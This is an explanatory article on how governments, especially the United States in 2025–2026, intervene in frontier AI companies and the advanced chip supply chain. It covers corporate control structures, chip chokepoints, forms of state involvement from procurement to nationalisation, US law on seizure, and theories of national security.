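# National security intervention in frontier AI companies and the advanced chip supply

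## How frontier AI companies are run and how AI chips are made

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments have come to treat the models and the chips they run on as matters of national security. In 2025 and 2026 several governments, especially that of the United States, intervened in both industries on those grounds. Intervention here means any use of state power or money meant to change what a company does, from contract terms to seizure. The disputes that followed are hard to judge without knowing who controls the companies and where their chips come from.

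### Weights, releases and hosted access

Frontier AI companies make neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called model weights. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the prediction's error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across trillions of fragments. Further training then rewards useful answers and discourages dangerous ones.

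Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2. Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars if the trend held, which would leave perhaps five to ten companies for a government to watch. The forecast depends on more computing power continuing to produce better models.

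Once training ends, a model's weights are stored in a file. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

Some companies publish the file containing a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with their main models. Users can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it for new purposes and remove its refusals. The developer does not see what users do with the model and cannot recall the copies.

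OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control, although OpenAI and Google have also released the weights of smaller models. With hosted access, a customer sends a request through a website, an app or a programming interface and receives only the answer. The company can keep records, block a user, quickly change the model or switch it off.

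Cloud providers such as Amazon also run copies of a developer's model for their own clients, including government agencies whose classified networks have no link to the public internet. The client never holds the weights, but the developer sees much less of what the client does than when it runs the model itself, and it needs the provider's cooperation to change anything.

Model weights can be stolen even when they are kept on a server. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for them. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, while the fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had yet reached the third level.

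Most labs do not own all the chips they use, and renting them is a huge expense. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal count quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Google is due $111 billion of the cloud payments, and it also owns shares in Anthropic and sells competing models.

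### Who can overrule management

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders rarely give orders, and their power comes from being able to replace the board. That power depends on how many votes they hold, which may not match how much they invested, because a company can issue some shares with many votes and others with none.

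Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is closest to this pattern. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and the lab is now a division of Google, which Alphabet owns. Its head reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, gave up its daily management to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a wider restructuring after model delays and a series of senior departures.

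Alphabet's board oversees Pichai. Alphabet (2026) put forward ten board candidates in June, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public can buy carry one. The two founders held 52% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Together, they can therefore choose the directors and defeat any motion from other shareholders. All ten shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting failed.

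OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Their duty to balance these interests is difficult to enforce from outside, since only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over it.

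**OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, is controlled by a charity. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The present structure dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company at that point, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's control comes from special shares, not its 26% stake. These shares give it alone the right to appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time.

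OpenAI's restructuring could go ahead only if two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, did not object, and the conditions went beyond the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety or security questions. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

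The Foundation's independence in practice is less certain. At the restructuring, all of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be held back and had met no resistance. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. The OpenAI Foundation has since given a board seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser, who will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. A listing could bring in many new shareholders.

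**Anthropic** went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Control is divided between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, the trust has general authority to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues.

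The trust's board majority depends on a seat it cannot fill alone. Of the seven seats, the trust fills three directly and the stockholders, in effect the founders, fill another three. The trust proposes a name for the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must agree, and Boston 25 News reported that the founders were expected to control that committee. On this count, neither side can fill four seats against the other's wishes. thezvi reads the filing as more favourable to the founders, who could overrule the trust with the support of Anthropic's employees, who hold a separate class of voting shares. The trustees also cannot instruct managers, so if they object to a decision, their remedy is to remove directors.

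Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the board splits into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once favoured staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at a single election.

### From a design to a data centre

A chain of companies on three continents produces the chips that train and run these models. One such chip is Nvidia's Blackwell, which reached customers in late 2024.

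Nvidia, a Californian company, designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software, most of it from three suppliers, then send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, across two pieces of silicon.

The foundry is TSMC, which makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan and some in Arizona. It builds each chip in dozens of layers on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material beneath. A wafer spends months in the factory as TSMC repeats these steps.

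The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, making the tin give off the light. Air and glass would absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off extremely smooth mirrors. One machine costs about $200 million, and the newest type costs considerably more. Older machines use light of 193 nanometres. A factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, as the Chinese foundry SMIC does, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

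A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes by length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor but no longer does. One company's 3-nanometre process may differ a good deal from another's. A newer node still fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity for each calculation. AI chips do not always use the newest node. For example, TSMC makes Blackwell on a refined version of its 5-nanometre technology.

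A fast AI processor spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait. Its makers stack eight or more memory chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and supply the stack for mounting right beside the processor.

In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts Blackwell's two processor pieces and eight memory stacks on a base with wiring far denser than an ordinary circuit board can carry. A shortage of packaging capacity delays finished chips even when processors and memory are plentiful. Other firms then build the packaged chips into servers, with up to 72 chips in a rack, and cloud companies install the racks in data centres with the power and cooling to run them. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a site drawing 5 gigawatts, about what a city of a million people uses.

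The number of firms able to do the work varies a great deal along the way.

| Step | Firms able to do it for leading AI chips |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia leads; AMD, Google, Amazon and several others also design AI chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | One: ASML |
| Manufacture at the newest nodes | Three: TSMC, by far the largest; Samsung; and Intel, in which the US government took a stake in 2025 |
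| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC does most of it; Intel, Samsung and a few packaging specialists have some capacity |
| Servers and data centres | Many |

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that losing or controlling one affects everyone downstream. By Belfield's count, the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear technology, which governments have policed for decades. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59.

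Governments must therefore decide how far to direct the companies that develop frontier models, and how far to direct the supply of the chips those companies depend on.

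## Forms of state involvement, from buying services to ownership

Owning much of a company and directing it are separate things, and a government can do either without the other. Nine forms of involvement range from a purchase, which can give the state the least control, to full nationalisation, which can give it the most. The order matters because a government that chooses a strong measure has to explain why a milder one would not be enough.

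| Form | Who decides | What the company can refuse | Support in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase with conditions | The agency and the company jointly | The sale | Procurement and contract law |
| Voluntary undertaking | The company | The promise, and in practice often its performance | None needed |
| Testing before release | The company if testing is voluntary, an agency if it is compulsory | Everything, or nothing | An executive order for voluntary tests; compulsory ones need a statute |
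| Attorney general's approval of a change in company form | A state attorney general, subject to the courts | The conditions, if it keeps its old form | State charity law |
| Licensing with a power to block | A regulator | Nothing, if it wants to release the model | A new statute |
| Compelled production | The president or a department | Orders that fall outside the statute | Defense Production Act |
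| Part ownership | Whoever holds the votes | Issuing new shares to the state, unless a statute compels it | A statute that supplies the money or the power |
| Single government-run project | The government | Joining, unless a statute compels it | An act of Congress to fund it |
| Full nationalisation | The government, as owner | Nothing, though it can sue for payment | A statute, plus compensation under the Constitution |

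### Contracts and promises

In a purchase with conditions, an agency buys access to a model and writes requirements into the contract, such as where the provider stores data or which security tests the model must pass. A company that refuses the terms loses only that customer, so conditions have more force when the whole government applies them. One proposed federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would require a model to be assessed before agencies could buy it. In comments on that framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the gate would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, has enough staff to keep up with new models.

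A voluntary undertaking is a promise a company makes to the government without a contract. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits. The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies set no deadlines until December, when they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials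 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

A company that breaks a public promise can still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has long treated such failures as possible deception. Baker Botts notes that the commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

### Testing before release and the order of June 2026

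Testing before release gives officials access to a model while its developer can still change it or hold it back. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), his administration mostly dismissed the security risks and concentrated on overriding state AI laws until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

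The order Trump signed on 2 June allows officials up to 30 days with a model, but an earlier draft, which he was due to sign on 21 May, gave them 90. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called hours before the signing to argue that 90 days would slow American labs in their competition with China, and Trump cancelled it.

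Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. One purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The period ends when the first of these partners receives the model, which may be well before the public does, though many accounts describe it as a review before public release. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

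Section 3(c) of the order bars using it to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement, so compulsory tests would need a statute. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to require them, the American AI Security Act, in November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the models. If the government missed its deadline, developers could deploy anyway, whereas licence applicants normally have to wait.

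### Attorneys general and the restructuring of OpenAI

State attorneys general acquired a say over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Assets donated to a charity must keep serving its purpose, and an attorney general can go to court to protect them. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because its headquarters and charitable assets are there.

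In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general let the restructuring proceed in October 2025, subject to conditions, and neither had to prove that any model was dangerous. OpenAI could have refused the conditions by keeping its old structure, but billions of dollars of investment depended on the change.

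This route exists only because a charity happens to control the company. No charity controls Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so an attorney general could not use the same power to put conditions on them.

### Licensing and the three bills in Congress

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. No federal statute required this in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only one of the three is a full licensing scheme. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

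**The FRONTIER Act**, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the least prescriptive. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That threshold is about five times Belfield's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4. The July text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

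The Foundation for American Innovation praised that version of the bill, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it left the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer. Both descriptions can be right, since the government could have the power to suspend a model without developers needing its permission to release one. Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to verify the companies' work and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

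The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent organisations.

**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as letting the agency ban fully automated AI research. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost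 immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

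A state can also license the company instead of the model. Under a charter proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The conditions would extend well beyond model safety to the company's governance, including board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

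### Compelled production under the Defense Production Act

Compelled production means ordering a company to supply something it would rather not, or to serve the government before its other customers. The main US law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president, or a department acting for the president, give a contract priority. A supplier must normally accept such an order and fill it ahead of ordinary ones. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. If filling the order delays deliveries to other customers, the Act protects the supplier from their claims for damages. Title III lets the government lend, buy or promise to buy in order to expand production. Title VII lets it demand information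 it needs to administer the Act.

Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on AI training. Defenders of the order could point to the Act's broad definition of national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and to the government's need to know what industry can produce. Critics replied that Congress wrote the law to obtain goods, while the order demanded reports whether or not the government meant to buy anything. Trump revoked the order, which ended the requirement but left the legal question unresolved.

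Even on the broad reading, a right to require reports would not let the government stop a training run. The Title I power to allocate materials, services and facilities comes closer, because the government could use it to direct chips or data-centre capacity away from a commercial run and into defence work. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

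The dispute over contract terms became a practical matter in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on Anthropic. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that its limits on use are terms of sale, and that a model retrained to drop them would be a new product that it does not supply. The government could answer that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment, and that a department's regulations cannot narrow a power Congress gave the president. The law's drafters had factories in mind, and its text does not resolve the dispute.

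### Owning a company and running it

Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and the value of its assets, while control is the ability to decide what the company does. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with a minority of OpenAI's shares. Governments can also separate ownership from control, for example with a golden share, a special share that lets a state veto certain decisions without owning most of the company.

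Part ownership means the state holds some of a company's shares. A company can decline to issue new shares to the government, but once it is listed, it cannot stop a government with the money and legal authority from buying existing ones. Buntz reports that in June 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies.

In a government-run project, the state brings frontier research into a single programme and sets its goals, staffing and security, without necessarily owning the companies involved. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US government owned the main plants, while contractors such as DuPont built and ran them.

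Full nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to state ownership. An AI developer's assets would include its model weights, its contracts and any chips it owned. The state would also need the cloud providers that rent the developer the rest of its chips. Researchers would still be free to resign.

### Legal limits on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run them for the government, so the state took control without taking ownership. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do this, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave it to him. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

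Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has influenced later cases the most. Under his framework, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI company today without a statute authorising it would have doubtful legal authority. That authority could become weaker if Congress passed one of the three bills, because a court might take Congress's choice of testing and emergency halts as a rejection of seizure.

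The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, if the government pays fair compensation. The provision covers "articles or materials" from a "plant, mine, or other facility", and it is doubtful that model weights fit that description.

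Even when the US government has the authority to take private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", usually market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property, and unpublished model weights would probably qualify. The government may also have to pay for temporary control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), it had to cover losses from its wartime operation of a mine. Anthropic's record public offering, which sold only part of the company, gives some idea of how much compensation a takeover could require. Rules that restrict what owners do with their property usually require no compensation, which gives a government that wants control a strong financial reason to regulate instead of buying.

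### Soft nationalisation as a forecast

In 2024 the AI governance researcher Deric Cheng predicted that the United States would take roughly this course. Cheng called it soft nationalisation, meaning that state control grows through many separate measures while ownership stays private. Cheng reasoned that private US companies lead in a technology that affects the balance of power, and that Washington is determined to keep its military and technological advantage. Cheng therefore expected officials to add controls as their security concerns grew, choosing from thirteen groups of measures that range from reporting duties to government seats on company boards.

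On this view, full nationalisation is a last resort. American policymakers tend to believe that competition produces innovation, and would fear losing it. Several labs are closely integrated with corporations worth more than $1 trillion, which would oppose nationalisation in court and in Congress. Cheng's main reason was that some combination of lighter measures would nearly always give the government what it wanted.

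A common reply is that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry. If they became convinced that AI far beyond human ability was close and might escape control, they would find the money and change the law. Cheng answered that ownership would add little to the control the government could already exert, and that officials would try many lighter measures in the years it took them to become so alarmed.

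Events up to December 2026 mostly fit the forecast. The government has not nationalised any frontier lab, but lighter measures have accumulated: the voluntary review, the Accord and, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators closely resemble one of Cheng's measures, permanent government liaisons modelled on nuclear inspectors.

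The path has been less steady than Cheng expected. Washington introduced a compulsory reporting rule, repealed it, and then adopted a voluntary scheme after a model alarmed officials. Cheng also predicted that Washington would not slow its own developers without an international agreement that included China. The cut from 90 days to 30 supports that, but the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would contradict it if Congress passed them. The claim about a last resort remains untested, since someone who expects nationalisation only in a severe emergency would also have predicted none so far.

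### Two hard cases

Some observers think the June order already comes close to creating a review that is voluntary in law but that no company dares refuse. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) describes it as possibly "voluntary on paper", and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's compulsory approval would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic gives companies reason to be careful. They still have some influence, though, if a few telephone calls could help cut the review period by two thirds.

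Whether such a review is voluntary depends on what would happen to a company that refused it. If the company would lose only goodwill and early help from officials, the review is voluntary. If officials would use another power to stop the release, the review works as a licence and that power is its legal basis. The company may then be worse off than under an explicit licensing law, which would normally give it published standards, a deadline and a decision it could challenge in court. The June order creates no rights that a developer can enforce, so a statute such as the MONITOR Act could limit officials' power as well as add to it.

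If a state owned half of a company's shares but had no vote, it would have less control than a licence or even a demanding purchase contract would give it. It would receive half of any dividends and half the gain if the company grew, but it could not choose a director or stop a release.

Such a holding would still give the state some influence. Delaware law lets even non-voting shareholders vote on certain charter changes that would harm their class of shares. In a public benefit corporation, a holder of half the shares would also easily meet the minimum stake for suing the directors over their duty to the public. But the holding might influence the state more than the company, because tightening safety rules for the company would lower the value of the state's own investment.

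## What makes a risk a matter of national security

Governments justify most of these measures on grounds of national security, which has a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, it means defending a country's people, territory and government against attack and coercion. Coercion can work without force, as when one country threatens to cut off a supply that another cannot do without. In the broad sense, it also includes economic strength and a lead in important technologies, because both help a country defend itself.

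The broad sense has had serious supporters. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said in 1971 that "trade policy is national security policy". But the broad sense rules out very little. If a lead in AI counts as security, a government could subsidise its AI labs to extend the lead, exempt them from safety rules so that they move faster, or take them over so that rivals cannot steal their work. It could ban chip sales to a rival to slow the rival down, or allow them so that its own chipmakers earn more to spend on research. Officials could defend all of these policies as protecting the lead, even though some contradict each other.

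### Security for whom, from what and at what cost

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Wolfers (1952) warned that the term "national security" could let everyone put an attractive name on "whatever policy he favors". One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a mainly economic shipping project. Its supporters spoke mostly of its value for wartime defence, while some opponents said it would be vulnerable to attack.

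Wolfers thought the term had meaning. He defined security in the objective sense as the absence of threats to values a country already has, such as independence or wealth, and in the subjective sense as the absence of fear for those values. The two can differ because some countries exaggerate a danger and others overlook it.

More security always requires giving up something else that people value, and beyond some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. A country that builds up its power may also frighten its neighbours into doing the same, which leaves it no safer. Wolfers concluded that a call for national security means little until the speaker says how much security the country should seek and by what means.

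In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) turned this advice into seven questions. They help identify which claims officials can check, as two common claims about AI show.

| Baldwin's question | "We must stop hostile states stealing model weights" | "We must keep our lead in AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | People whom a thief could attack with the model | The country, or perhaps its AI companies |
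| For which values? | Lives and working infrastructure | Prosperity, prestige and military strength |
| How much? | Enough to defeat most attempts by a capable state | No stated limit |
| From what threats? | Theft by a foreign intelligence service | Another country's progress |
| By what means? | Guarded servers, vetted staff, official warnings | Almost any |
| At what cost? | Security spending and slower research | Rarely stated |
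| Over what period? | Until better models are widely available | Indefinitely |

Baldwin did not expect every speaker to answer all seven questions every time, but anyone comparing policies needs to know their means, cost and time period. Baldwin wrote that a concept of security that covers all of a country's values is "virtually useless" for telling one policy goal from another.

The case for spending more on security depends on how much good the next increment would do compared with other uses of the money. A common counterargument is that security must come first because people can enjoy nothing else without it. Baldwin pointed out that the same is true of air, water and food, and nobody concludes that a country should spend everything on food.

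Baldwin also changed Wolfers's definition of security to a low probability of damage to acquired values, because building codes reduce the damage from earthquakes without making them less likely. Under this definition, a threat does not need an enemy behind it, which matters for AI. A model that broke into a power network without being told to would do the same damage as a hostile hacker, so it makes sense to count both as attacks even under the narrow meaning.

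### Securitisation

Calling something a security issue can also change what a government is able to do about it. This is the idea behind securitisation, a theory that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed at length in *Security* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the stages an issue can pass through. At first, politicians and the public ignore it. It becomes political when governments debate it, make laws about it and spend money on it under the usual rules. It becomes a security issue when someone presents it as an urgent threat to survival and so places it outside those rules.

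Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compared calling something a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. Wæver saw that elites could easily use this right for their own purposes, and doubted that activists gained much by describing problems such as pollution as matters of security.

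AI policy in 2026 involves both kinds of politics. The three bills in Congress would go through hearings and votes. When the Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models, it used an existing export law rather than waiting for Congress to write rules for AI.

The theory explains what a security claim does, but a government cannot use it to determine whether the danger is real. Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which would mean they could never be wrong. Buzan and colleagues also required an audience to accept the claim, so legislators, judges and voters can reject it, but they need a standard for deciding when to do so.

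### Costs that fall on others

Economics offers part of that standard, because it can explain why a company that is neither careless nor malicious might leave a danger unaddressed. An external cost is an uncompensated harm that a company's activity causes to people outside the company. A company that cares only about its own profits will ignore such costs.

Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on security that would cut the chance of someone stealing its model weights by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. (The figures are invented.) The developer's expected saving is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, so the spending is a poor investment for it. For society, including the developer, the expected saving is $550 million, more than five times the cost.

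In general, if a protective measure costs *c* and reduces the probability of harm by *d*, the company will pay for it when *dL* > *c*, where *L* is the company's own loss. Society would want the company to pay when *d*(*L* + *E*) > *c*, where *E* is the loss to others. The larger *E* is, the more of the protection society would want the company will leave out.

Companies also underpay for protection they share. If ten firms would each gain $20 million from a defence that costs $100 million, it is worth building, but no firm will pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others. The same problem affects repairs to widely used software and spare chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan, which would help every chip buyer in a crisis, including those that had not paid for it.

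Neither argument is specific to national security. A factory that pollutes a river also imposes external costs, and governments usually respond by fining or taxing the polluter or making it liable for the damage. Liability works less well against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, and victims may be unable to show which model an attacker used. External costs are a reason for some public action, but the case for security powers also depends on the claim that the harm would come through attack or coercion.

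### The security exception in trade law

Trade law raises the question of how far to trust a government that says its security is at stake. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, limits the barriers that members may place on each other's goods. Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or supplies for a military establishment, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

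The drafters knew that governments might abuse the exception. In 1947 the American delegate said it had to leave some latitude but must not be so broad that countries could pass off commercial measures as security measures.

A WTO panel first interpreted Article XXI in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Russia had made goods travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan enter through Belarus, and had banned some of them from crossing its territory. It argued that Article XXI left the whole matter to its own judgment, and the United States supported that reading. The panel disagreed in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), finding that a member may judge what is necessary, but a panel decides whether one of the listed circumstances exists.

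The panel took an emergency to mean armed conflict, the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves. Members may define their own essential security interests but must do so in good faith. The panel called relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests a glaring example of bad faith. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a government must explain the interest it is protecting. The measure itself need only be a plausible way to protect that interest.

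Russia won because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The test is lenient, but the United States failed it in December 2022, when other WTO panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, so the rulings have never taken effect.

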